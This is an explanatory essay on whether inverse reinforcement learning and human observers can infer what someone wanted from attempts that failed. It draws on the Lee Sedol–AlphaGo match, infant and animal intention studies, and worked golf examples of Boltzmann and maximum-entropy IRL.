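# Preference and skill: can inferred preferences explain what a person tried and failed to do?

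## What does it mean to want something and lack the skill to do it?

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring tastes from purchases, and computer scientists have developed a family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The inference is fairly easy when the person is good at getting what they want. It is hard when they are not, because a poor result can mean that they didn't want a better one or that they didn't know how to get it, and the two can look the same to an observer.

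A Go match shows the difficulty well. Between 9 and 15 March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the best players in the world, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind. AlphaGo won every game but the fourth, and all five ended in resignation, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. So in four of the five games the last thing Lee did was to concede. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes up the match in a book about controlling AI. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, observes that Lee "played one or more moves that guaranteed he would lose", and that AlphaGo could, at least sometimes, detect this. It would be a mistake, Russell goes on, for AlphaGo to infer that Lee has a preference for losing. The reasonable inference is that he prefers to win and has computational limits that keep him from finding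 the right move every time. ("Guaranteed" is a little strong, since it holds only against an opponent who makes no slip afterwards, and AlphaGo did lose a game. The argument survives the quibble.)

An observer who wrongly assumes that a player never errs can reason correctly and still misjudge what the player wants. Go, like chess, has no chance or hidden information, so every position has a result that best play on both sides would produce. Suppose Lee has a position he could still win, and plays a move after which a perfect opponent wins. A player who never errs might play that move if he wanted to lose, but not if he wanted to win. An observer who is certain that Lee never errs must therefore conclude from this one move that he doesn't want to win, however well he played before it. Russell (2022) makes the same point about chess in *If We Succeed*, writing that a machine that assumes perfect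 rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose".

We can be confident that Russell's reading is right mostly because of evidence that a method given only the moves would not have. Lee earned an extra $20,000 for the game he won, and the winner of the match stood to take $1 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* records that he told reporters after the first game, "I never thought I would lose". Robohub's *Google's Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games* (2016) quotes him as "regretful about the result".

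### Reward, planner, policy

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour a method observes. A reward function formally represents the demonstrator's preferences by giving each state or action a number for how good it is for them. The simplest candidate for Lee gives 1 for a won game, 0 for a lost one, and nothing for the moves in between. IRL assumes that a reward function models human preferences well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds the same assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output.

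A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Lee's policy would give his likely move on any board. Nobody ever sees a whole policy. The match shows a few hundred of Lee's choices, in a game with roughly 10^170 positions.

Between the reward function and the policy stands the planner, which is whatever turns the one into the other, with all the agent's limits and biases included. Russell's own phrase is "cognitive architecture", which he glosses as "the thing that turns underlying preferences into behavior". In Lee's case it takes in how far he reads ahead, his feel for good shape, his tiredness and the clock. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

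π = p(R),

and the observer sees only samples from the left-hand side.

Skill is how well an agent's behaviour serves its own reward function. One can measure the lack of it by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy:

regret = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R).

The reward R appears in both terms, so the same behaviour can be skilled or unskilled depending on its goal. If Lee's reward is 1 for a win, he earned 0.2 per game in Seoul. If it is 1 for a loss, he earned 0.8, which would mean he played fairly well. We therefore can't judge how well someone performed until we decide what they wanted, but their performance was supposed to be our evidence of what they wanted.

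In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function, or a stream of rewards, and learns a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour, and Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls it the "dual" of the ordinary problem. Russell posed it in a 1998 conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell assumed that everything about the environment was known except the reward and that the demonstrator's policy was optimal, then looked for the reward functions that would make it so. Far too many reward functions meet this condition. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every policy optimal. Among the rewards that fit, they therefore preferred the one under which the demonstrator's action beats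 the next-best action by the largest margin, summed over all states. This rules out trivial rewards, but the method still can't account for mistakes, because it assumes the demonstrator is right. Later methods often allow for mistakes by using the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones.

People make inferences like this all the time. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes watching someone walk up to a cash machine, press some buttons and take the money. We see a person getting cash, not limbs moving along paths. If the person then steps back and does it again, we wonder whether they are trying to get round the withdrawal limit. If we notice a camera crew, we decide they are acting in a film. In all of Russell's explanations the person is competent, and he leaves out the possibility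 that they typed the wrong amount the first time.

### Five ways of falling short

"Lack of skill" can mean at least five things, which affect behaviour differently and mislead an observer in different ways.

The simplest kind of failure is execution error, a gap between the action a person intended and the one they produced. Someone rightly decides to pour tea into a cup, but their hand shakes and some of it lands in the saucer. If the tremor has no bias, repeated attempts scatter around the target, and an observer who saw enough of them could infer where the person was aiming. Go involves almost no execution error, because a stone ends up where the player puts it, so Lee's case is cleaner than most.

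Lee's trouble was limited foresight. Limited attention causes similar mistakes. A driver who read in the morning that the bridge is closed may still take her usual road home because the closure doesn't come to mind. Strong players have limits like these too. Russell estimates that a human life contains about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement. For comparison, he imagines a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest machine of the day, listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year it would only have reached sequences of eleven words. Nobody chooses the best possible life by comparing them all. People work inside what Russell calls "subroutines", such as finishing the sentence they are typing, and while they are inside one, most of the alternatives never occur to them. Some of those alternatives might be better, and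 the fact that a person didn't try them is poor evidence that she disliked them.

A person may also hold a false belief about what their actions do. Someone comes home to a cold house and turns the thermostat to 30 degrees, believing this will make the heating work harder. In an ordinary system, the room warms at the same speed and then keeps warming past the point of comfort. The action was sensible given the belief. Such a belief, true or false, is called the demonstrator's internal dynamics model. An observer who assumes that the model is true will infer that the person likes rooms at 30 degrees. More data makes this error worse because, unlike the shaky hand, which misses on all sides, the thermostat user misses in the same direction every evening, so each evening seems to confirm the inference.

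Sometimes the better option isn't available to the person. A wheelchair user goes two hundred metres round the building to the ramp while everyone else takes the steps. This person has made no mistake. Their regret may be zero when measured against the best policy open to them, and the shortfall appears only when someone compares them with people who can climb stairs. An observer who assumes they could have taken the steps will conclude that they prefer the longer route.

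Inferring preferences is also harder when the person is still learning. A new driver stalls at the lights in the first week and not in the tenth, so there is no single policy to infer anything from, and the early part of the record describes somebody who has since changed. Some of what learners do is practice, so a violin pupil who plays one bar slowly twenty times may detest that bar. When behaviour improves, it isn't obvious what changed. The pupil who plays better by spring may have acquired a better ear, or may have started to care. Russell raises the same question about "nudges", small changes to the way a choice is presented that steer people towards, say, saving for retirement. If the new habit outlasts the nudge, then either the person's cognitive architecture or their preferences have changed, and he thinks it is quite likely a bit of both.

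Real failures combine these causes. A clumsy foot, a wrong idea of what the clutch does, and the lorry in the mirror may all have helped stall the car. The list is also incomplete. In Russell's example, a frustrated mother, Harriet, slaps her ten-year-old and regrets it at once. She carried out the slap as she meant to, and she held no false belief about what a slap does. Russell would have a robot attribute the slap to anger and a lack of self-control rather than to sadism. That seems right, but the slap doesn't fit neatly under any of the five headings.

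### Three claims in one question

The question of whether inferred preferences can explain what someone tried and failed to do involves at least three claims. They need different evidence, and a method can satisfy one but not another.

The boldest claim is that preferences alone explain the failed behaviour. This means there is some reward function R such that a perfect planner, given R, would have done just what the demonstrator did. Such a function always exists, because one can write down a reward function that rewards only the observed acts, so finding one explains nothing. The inferred reward should also predict what the person does in situations that weren't used to infer it, and agree with independent evidence of what they want. "Lee prefers to lose" fits the losing moves but fails both tests. A flawless player with that preference would have lost the fourth game too, and would be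 unlikely to have played so many strong moves in the others. The claim does hold in some cases. Once the observer correctly understands the wheelchair user's options, an ordinary wish to get into the building by the shortest available route fully explains the detour, without any theory of error.

A more modest claim is that preferences together with a model of skill explain the behaviour. The observer infers a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) matches what the demonstrator did. The pair succeeds if it predicts the mistakes as well as the good moves, including which positions cause mistakes, how often, and how much worse play gets when time is short. It should also predict behaviour correctly when skill changes and preference does not. For example, the observer could show Lee the refutation of his move and let him take the move back. He will play elsewhere if he wants to win and had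 missed the refutation, but leave the stone where it is if he wants to lose. This is a much better test than watching another game, but most records of behaviour contain no such intervention.

The danger in this claim is that an observer who may choose any planner can make any reward fit the behaviour. A man who wanted to lose, but was so bad at losing that he kept playing excellent moves, would leave the same game record as Lee. A theorem shows that behaviour alone, without assumptions about the planner, cannot settle which pair of planner and reward is the true one. The model of skill therefore needs some other support. Russell suggests that people can get it by using their own minds to simulate someone else's. Machines can't do this, and he leaves the matter to psychology and neuroscience as "a very serious research problem". *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of his book, points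 out that the machine needs a good enough model of human mistakes and beliefs while it is still learning the preferences, and that the whole scheme seems sensitive to errors in those parts.

Engineers tend to care most about a third claim, that the inferred preferences let a machine do what the demonstrator meant to do. The measure is regret, which is how much a policy loses under the demonstrator's true reward compared with the best possible policy. The machine plans for the inferred reward R with its own abilities, and succeeds if its regret is low, or at least lower than the demonstrator's. Copying the demonstrator won't achieve this, because a perfect copy of Lee's policy loses to AlphaGo about as often as Lee does. Russell insists that a suitably designed machine that learns preferences from people will not behave like the people it observes. To do that, the machine must separate the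 preference from the policy.

Explaining why a person failed and building something that succeeds are separate achievements. DeepMind could build a program that wins at Go without a theory of how Lee Sedol thinks, because the rules define the aim of the game. Conversely, a perfect explanation of why a swimmer could not reach a drowning child would not be enough to build a machine that can swim.

Low regret also means little if it is computed with the wrong reward function. Suppose a machine infers that Lee wants to win and offers him an earpiece that relays AlphaGo's moves. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, this is an excellent policy. But The Decoder reported eight years after the match that Lee regarded Go as an art form bound up with his own character, and it is hard to believe that playing a machine's moves would have given him what he wanted from the match. We cannot tell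 from the five games whether he wanted just to win or to win by his own play, because he never had the chance to refuse such help.

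## How do people tell "could not" from "did not want to"?

Russell leaves to psychology the question of how human limits turn preferences into behaviour. Psychologists have made more progress on the related question of how an ordinary observer works out from someone's failure what that person was trying to do. Many of the experiments use infants and animals as the observers, since they can't ask the person what they meant.

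Experimenters stage failures because the person's goal and the result differ when an attempt fails. *Unwilling or unable?*, a 2023 study of dogs, points out that the two coincide when someone who wants to open a box opens it. Nobody can then tell which of the two a watching subject is responding to.

### Finishing what an adult could not

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty children, all within a week of 18 months old. Each sat on a parent's lap across a table from an experimenter with five objects, which the laboratory had built specially so that no child could have seen them before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard. The others were a loop that could hang on a prong, a string of beads with a cylinder to drop them in, a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg, and a box that buzzed when someone pressed its recessed button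 with a stick.

Ten children watched the experimenter complete each act three times. Another ten watched him try three times and fail each time. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, and he let go of the loop too far to the left of the prong, then too far to the right, then too low. He showed no disappointment in his face or his words. A third group saw him handle the objects for just as long but do something else with them, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object.

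The children who had seen only failures completed the act on 80% of trials (40 of 50), and those who had seen it succeed did so on 76% (38 of 50). The rate was 20% after the other handling and 24% with no demonstration. Eight of the ten children in the failure group succeeded with the very first object, so they can't have learned how over the course of the trials. The exception was the plastic square. Half the failure group never got it over the peg, but neither did six of the ten children who had watched the adult do it properly. Meltzoff looked at the videotapes again and put this down to clumsy fingers, which is the same kind of judgement he was studying in the children.

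Meltzoff also tested whether the movements alone suggested what to do. He gave sixty more children of the same age only the dumbbell. Half saw a woman try to pull it apart and fail. The other half saw a mechanical device whose pincers gripped the two ends, pulled outwards and slipped off in much the same way. Of the children who had watched the woman, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Both groups had watched closely and neither seemed frightened. Meltzoff concludes that children of this age understand people, but not inanimate things, in terms of goals and intentions.

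It is unclear how far this difference between people and machines extends. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, a 2024 review, found ten studies that used humanoid robots to examine how children understand actions, only one of which dealt with the intention behind a failed action.

The adult was also acting. Meltzoff says in a footnote that the experimenter's real intention was to give the impression of trying. Strictly speaking, then, he did what he meant to do, and the children who finished his actions were wrong about his intention. They relied on signs that usually go with a real attempt, which an actor can produce without wanting the result.

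### Do the objects give the answer away?

The children may instead have been responding to the objects' affordances, the uses that an object's shape allows. Waving a loop near a prong draws attention to the fact that the loop would hang there, and a child who notices this might hang it up without thinking about what the adult wanted. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this explanation in two experiments in London with replicas of Meltzoff's objects. Each experiment had forty infants in groups of ten.

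They added two new conditions. In one, the infant saw the objects at the start and the finished result, but a cardboard screen hid the experimenter's hands in between (for the box, the infant only heard the buzzer). In the other, the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back. The figures show the share of trials on which children completed the act within 20 seconds.

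| What the child saw | Meltzoff | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Start and result, hands hidden | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Other handling | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

Infants who saw no attempt, only the result or the parts held close together, did about as well as infants who watched someone fail. Huang and colleagues also scored each infant's first action. In the older group, 60% of first actions were the target act after a full demonstration, compared with 32% after failed attempts. It is odd that the infants who watched failures so often did something else first if they knew what the adult was trying to do. Huang and colleagues suggest that these infants were exploring the objects and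 found out how to use them along the way.

This shows that a high completion rate doesn't prove that a child has read an intention, though the children may still have read one. With ten infants in a group, the gap between 54% and 48% is about three trials in fifty, and an experiment that small could easily miss a real difference. The infants behind the screen had also seen the finished result, which Meltzoff's failure group never did, so their success doesn't tell us how his group worked out what to do. Holding the parts close together may also have suggested an intention, since an adult who holds a loop just in front of a prong for ten seconds looks rather like one who is about to hang it up. Huang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and showed each arrangement only once, because a repeated display might have looked like repeated attempts.

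They also argue that a child who copies intended acts should copy the "other handling" too, since the adult meant to do that and succeeded. In their study, such copying made up only 6% of the infants' first actions. But nine of the ten children in Meltzoff's "other handling" group copied at least one such act, and on average they copied 2.6 out of five. The two laboratories scored behaviour differently, and I doubt we can rely much on this argument until someone explains why the results conflict.

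Later work has not settled the dispute. Huang and colleagues report that Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated Meltzoff's finding in 1999, with 18-month-olds completing the act on 72% of trials after failed attempts. Children of 12 months seldom did, and seeing only the end result helped neither age group as much. But later experimenters made the objects move as they would in a failed attempt, with nobody touching them, and infants then completed the act about as often as after watching a person fail. That is hard to reconcile with Meltzoff's result from his mechanical device. The results may differ because he used the device only with the dumbbell, which has no separate part to bring near another, so its movements reveal less about the intended act than those of a loop beside a prong. If so, the best evidence that children read intentions comes from a single object, though it is the one whose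 use is hardest to guess.

### Unwilling or unable

A child in Meltzoff's experiment had to work out a result that nobody had shown her. Other researchers removed this demand by using a result the subject already knew and wanted. In *Unwilling Versus Unable* (2005), Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello had a woman hand toys to infants. Sometimes she didn't hand one over, either because she was unwilling (she teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself) or because she was unable (she dropped it, for example). Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, and reached or looked away more. The outcome can't explain this difference, because the infants went without the toy in both cases. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

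Call, Hare and colleagues had already tried this with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004). According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, a person repeatedly gave a chimpanzee food through a glass panel, but on some trials did not. When he was unwilling, he stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the ape with it. A person who teases moves differently from one who fumbles, and an ape might react to the movement alone. The experimenters therefore paired each unwilling act with two unable ones in which the food and the person's gaze moved in much the same way. For instance, they paired teasing with accidentally dropping the food on its way to the ape. Without any training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station sooner with an unwilling person than with an unable one.

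Dogs make a similar distinction. The Royal Society's *Does your pup understand your intentions?*, a summary of the 2023 study, reports that dogs reacted more impatiently when a person teasingly pulled a treat back than when she clumsily dropped it. The researchers tracked the dogs' movements in three dimensions.

Matching the movements rules out some alternative explanations but not all of them, because the acts must still differ in some way that the animal can notice. An animal that has lived among people may have learned that food tends to follow a fumble and tends not to follow a tease. This seems possible for dogs, since *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021) describes their concept of human goals as resting largely on trial and error. The paper also distinguishes an intention to do something later, such as walking the dog tomorrow, from the intention that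 guides a movement now. The unwilling-or-unable experiments concern only the second kind. An animal could correctly judge whether the experimenter meant to let go of the treat with no idea of her wider plans.

An observer who recognizes a failed attempt may still have to work out whether the person wanted the immediate result or something it would lead to. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, Woo (2023) showed 8-month-old infants and 15-month-old toddlers a character who tried and failed to open a box with a toy inside while two others watched. The toys then changed places, and the two onlookers opened different boxes. The character might have wanted to open that particular box or to get the toy, and after the swap a helper could no longer serve both aims. Woo links differences in the children's evaluations of the two helpers to their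 developing understanding of means and ends.

That experiment infers children's understanding from their attitudes to helpers, and the evidence for those attitudes has weakened. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, found evidence against a preference for helpers in the original task, in which one character helps or hinders another on a hill. FORRT's *Infants generate goal‐based action predictions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the result in its title, by Ganglmayer and colleagues in 2019. It failed, and the infants anticipated paths, not goals. Nobody appears to have directly repeated either Meltzoff's experiment or the unwilling-or-unable one between 2024 and 2026. The failed replications of related studies don't refute these two experiments, but they are a reason not to rely heavily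 on groups of ten.

### The judgement as arithmetic

Suppose that observers do infer goals. Bayes' rule then gives a simple account of how they might do it:

P(goal | actions, ability) ∝ P(actions | goal, ability) × P(goal).

The observer estimates how likely the person's actions would be given a particular goal and level of ability, then multiplies that by how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled so that they add up to one across all possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same structure, with a reward function in place of the goal and a planner in place of the ability.

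Take Meltzoff's loop, with invented numbers. The person either wants to hang the loop on the prong or wants it on the table, and beforehand the two seem equally likely. On each try the observer sees the loop go up to the prong and fall just beside it. A clumsy person who wants to hang it does this half the time, and a deft one 2% of the time. Someone who wants the loop on the table has little reason to lift it there first, so give that 5%. If tries are independent, three in a row have these probabilities:

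- clumsy, wants to hang it: 0.5³ = 0.125
- deft, wants to hang it: 0.02³ = 0.000008
- wants it on the table: 0.05³ = 0.000125

The same movements can lead an observer to opposite conclusions, depending on what the observer knows about the person's ability. An observer who knows that the person is clumsy should be 99.9% sure that the person wants to hang the loop, but one who knows that the person is deft should be only 6% sure.

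Repeated failure can count for or against a goal, depending on what the observer sees. Suppose a screen hides everything except where the loop ends up. Someone who wants it on the table gets it there every time, and a clumsy person who wants to hang it leaves it there half the time. If the two goals start out equally likely, the chance that a person known to be clumsy wants to hang the loop is one in three after it lands on the table once, and one in nine after it lands there three times. Each further failure makes that goal less likely. If the observer can also see the loop pass the prong on its way to the table, repeated failures look like repeated attempts to hang it.

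Usually the observer doesn't know the person's ability either. They must then judge both together:

P(goal, ability | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, ability) × P(goal) × P(ability).

Even if only one person in ten is clumsy, after three near misses the observer is about 99% sure that the person wants to hang the loop, and about 99% sure that the person is clumsy. This works because the observer already had definite ideas about how clumsy and deft people behave. Some researchers argue that people can interpret each other's behavior only because they share such assumptions from the start.

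Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out a full version of this account in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Adults watched a figure move through a simple maze and rated which of several places it was heading for. Their ratings closely matched those of a model that assumed the figure planned its route fairly well. This supports the general account, but the figure never failed to carry out a step, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ability term, the part that matters here. Researchers have developed that part using computer models of planners that make mistakes.

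### Costs that depend on who is acting

A person may also fail because they judged the thing not worth the trouble. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and Tenenbaum, in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (2016), propose that people from childhood onwards understand others as weighing rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost.

Observers assume that a person chooses the option with the highest utility, and that the same act is harder for some people than for others. Climbing a stair is easy for most adults but hard for someone with a bad knee. When a person declines to do something, the observer learns only that the reward was not worth the effort for that person. A refusal is therefore strong evidence that the person did not care about the reward if the act would have been easy for them, but weak evidence if it would have been hard.

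Toddlers seem to consider competence when they judge someone who refuses to help. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz showed them two agents who reached the same goal, one with much less time and effort than the other. The children preferred the more competent agent. In a further experiment, both agents refused to help. The children still preferred the more competent agent, but they judged the less competent one to be nicer. Since both had refused, this judgment must have depended on what the children knew about competence. Nor can it be explained by a general liking for one agent, because a child would then have chosen the same agent both times.

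People can also use known preferences to infer ability. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found in *Children's Understanding of the Costs and Rewards Underlying Rational Action* (2015) that five- and six-year-olds who knew what two agents liked could use the agents' choices to work out which one was less able.

These experiments are about whether a person chooses to act. Someone who tries and fails did choose to act, and the same reasoning extends to them if we add the chance of success. Trying is worthwhile when

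(chance of success) × reward > cost.

How much a person's effort reveals about what they wanted depends on the chance of success they believed they had. Suppose a girl spends twenty minutes trying to open a jar with a stiff lid. If she believed she had a one-in-four chance, the contents must be worth more than eighty minutes of such effort to her. If she was sure the lid would open, they need only be worth more than twenty. So if her true chance was one in four but she was sure of success, an observer who assumes she knew the true odds will overestimate how much she wanted the contents.

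### Which cues have evidence behind them

Experiments support well the idea that people use what they know about someone's ability, since the toddlers judged the same refusal differently depending on the person's competence. The evidence is also good that people use the way someone withholds a thing, but teasing and fumbling differ in several ways, and the experiments don't show which of these differences the subjects used.

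Observers also respond to signs that an act was an accident. *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, a 2017 study of Tonkean macaques that shares its main title with the chimpanzee experiment, describes an experiment in which infants of 14 to 18 months watched an adult do something and exclaim either "There!" or "Whoops!". They imitated the "There!" acts significantly more. It also describes an experiment in which an adult deliberately placed a marker on one box and accidentally dropped it on another. When looking for food, two- and three-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans all chose the deliberately marked box more often, though a similar experiment with chimpanzees found no such effect.

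There is little evidence that several tries convey an intention better than one. Meltzoff built into his demonstrations an idea from the psychologist Fritz Heider's work on adults, that multiple, effortful tries convey an intention. Every child in the failure group saw three tries, so the experiment can't show that three are better than one. In the younger London group, infants who saw the parts held together once did as well as those who saw three failures. Repetition should help when the movements point at the goal, but that prediction rests only on the arithmetic above.

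Toddlers used time and effort to tell the two agents apart, which supports treating visible effort as a sign of competence. If people weigh effort against reward before acting, effort should also show how much they want something, and most of us surely think this way. But none of these experiments varied effort alone and asked about desire.

Correction is the most speculative cue. Meltzoff's experimenter missed to the left, then to the right, then too high or too low, much as someone adjusting after each miss would. The experiments did not include a comparison with a person who missed in the same place every time. An observer might well conclude that such a person was aiming at that place, and would be wrong if the person had consistently misjudged where their hand would go.

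## What do standard methods infer from a demonstrator who keeps failing?

The children in Meltzoff's experiment could see a hand slip off a dumbbell, but standard inverse reinforcement learning methods receive only a record of situations and the action the demonstrator chose in each. They combine this record with an assumption, made in advance, about how well the demonstrator chooses. That assumption largely determines what the methods infer from repeated failure.

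Suppose a golfer plays the same hole every week. A pond lies between the tee and the green, and she can try to hit over it or play safely around it to the fairway. When she tries to hit over it, the ball reaches the green one time in five and otherwise lands in the pond. The observer knows these odds, assumes she does too, and weighs two hypotheses about her reward. Under G, she wants to reach the green, so the green is worth 1 to her, the fairway 0.4 and the pond 0. Under P, she wants to hit the ball into the pond, so the values of the green and the pond are swapped. Hardly anyone plays golf to hit ponds, so if a method favours P, something has gone wrong. In ten rounds, she tries to hit over the pond nine times and goes around it once.

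### If she never errs

Suppose the observer assumes, as Ng and Russell did in 2000, that the demonstrator always takes the best action. The observer first writes down the possible situations and actions, and the chance that each action leads to each result. For every candidate reward function they then work out what each action is worth, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average value of the situation that follows).

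Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Finally, the methods discard every candidate under which the demonstrator could have done better.

The golfer makes one decision per round, so Q is just an average over the places where the ball may land. Under G, going over is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and going around is worth 0.4. Under P, going over is worth 0.8 and going around is still worth 0.4. A flawless golfer would therefore always go around under G and always go over under P. This golfer did both, so the observer has to reject both hypotheses. The only rewards left are those that make the two shots equal in value, such as zero for everything. Ng and Russell's rule of preferring the reward with the widest margin can't help, because no reward gives a margin to both shots.

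### If better shots are merely likelier

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action)).

The number β, the inverse temperature, says how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to never erring. With two actions, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × the difference in value), so she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. With β = 5 the golfer's choices look like this:

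| Hypothesis | Value of going over | Value of going around | P(over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: she wants the green | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| P: she wants the pond | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

Nine shots over and one around then favour P over G by

(0.88 / 0.27)⁹ × (0.12 / 0.73) ≈ 7,000 to 1.

The splashes don't affect this calculation. A ball hit over the pond has an 80% chance of landing in the water whatever the golfer wants, so that figure appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that if the observer knows how the environment behaves, only the choices are evidence about the reward. A friend who saw her wince at every splash would have a better idea of what she wanted, but the record contains only her actions, and wincing isn't one of them.

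### Why more data cures slips and not habits

Another golfer might want the green, know her odds and err only at random, as the model assumes. She would hit over the water about 27% of the time. If she does so in three of ten rounds, the record favours G by about 9,000 to 1, and each further round multiplies those odds by about 2.7 on average. Her slips don't mislead the inference for long because the model predicts that someone who wants the green will slip at about that rate, and that someone who wants the pond will hit over the water far more often.

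The original golfer is more like the thermostat user. Eighteen shots over the pond in twenty rounds favour P by about 50 million to 1, because the model allows for random errors but not for a lasting one, such as a mistaken belief that she usually clears the pond. If she hits over in more than about 60% of rounds, the observer grows ever surer that she wants the pond, and if in fewer, that she wants the green. A rate of 60% fits neither hypothesis, but the ratio doesn't show this because it only compares the two.

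Knowing that golfers rarely aim for ponds delays the error but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the observer starts out believing that only one golfer in a million aims for ponds. After ten rounds, the observer still puts the chance that this golfer does at under 1%, but after twenty, the estimate is about 98%.

Allowing the observer a wider range of hypotheses makes its mistake less silly but harder to notice. Suppose the pond is still worth 0 and the fairway 0.4, but the green can be worth any amount. A golfer who knows her odds will hit over the pond nine times in ten if the green is worth about 4.2 to her, more than ten times the fairway. The observer therefore correctly infers that she wants the green but overestimates how much. A machine that acted on this reward would take shots with a one-in-five chance of success on her behalf, even when the fairway is the better bet by her own values.

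### Maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL

Two methods made probabilistic choice standard in the field. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) credit the first use of probabilistic choice in IRL to Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Bayesian IRL applies Bayes' rule to a prior over reward functions (their probabilities before any behaviour is observed), using the Boltzmann formula for the probability of each action. There are usually far too many reward functions to list, so a program moves among them at random, visiting each in proportion to its final probability. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer, which helps when the record of behaviour is short. If G and P are the only candidates, the method reduces to the calculation just given.

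*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey, 2008) describes behaviour by features, such as the miles of motorway in a route, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. Many policies would collect the same average amount of each feature as the demonstrator did. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are, so that it assumes no more than the demonstrations require. Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2010 that this is preferable to margin methods, which require the demonstration to be clearly better than every alternative, because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

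The program starts with a guess at the weights. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the policy those weights imply, then forwards to find how much of each feature that policy would collect. It raises the weight of any feature the demonstrator collected more of than the policy would, lowers the others, and repeats these steps until the amounts match. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data not used for fitting.

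Taxi drivers are good at reaching their destinations, but our golfer often misses the green. Suppose we give the program her shots instead, with green, fairway and pond as the features and every weight starting at zero. It initially predicts that she is equally likely to play over the pond or to play safe. She actually plays over the pond more often than that, so she reaches the green more often than predicted (0.18 times per round against 0.10) and lands in the pond much more often (0.72 against 0.40). The loop therefore raises the weight on the pond four times as fast as the weight on the green, and it keeps this proportion until the predicted amounts match the observed ones. The program ends up inferring that she values the pond most, because her ball lands there so often.

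The 2008 version counts randomness in the environment as well as in the person's choices, which, as Rawat and Rust note, biases it towards risk. Applied to the golfer with β = 5, its formula predicts that someone who wants the green will hit over the pond about 80% of the time. Her ten rounds then favour wanting the pond over wanting the green by only 1.2 to 1. That is a much better conclusion, but it comes from treating her as if she could partly choose where the ball came down. Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 version counts only the randomness in the choices, and for a single decision like hers it agrees with the Boltzmann model.

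### Is a random choice a mistake?

The formula doesn't explain why people take the better action only most of the time. Rawat and Rust compare two explanations. Economists usually assume that people always take the best action, but that the observer can't see all of its value. They add a term ε(a) to the visible reward r(s, a) to represent a taste that changes from one occasion to the next and that only the chooser knows. If these tastes follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann choices to the observer. IRL researchers get the same probabilities by adding an entropy term to the reward, which gives unpredictable policies a bonus.

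Economists read an apparent error as a sensible choice. If the golfer goes over 27% of the time, an economist would say that in those weeks she was bored with the safe shot or wanted to impress a friend. Given that taste, going over was the best thing to do, and the splash was bad luck. On the entropy reading, she gives up some expected reward for variety. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of her own policy, though they mention a proposal by Matějka and McKay in which entropy represents the effort of finding out which option is better. Someone who uses maximum entropy only to avoid assuming too much needn't take a view on whether the golfer erred. Bayesian IRL, by contrast, treats the randomness in her choices as a failure to optimize.

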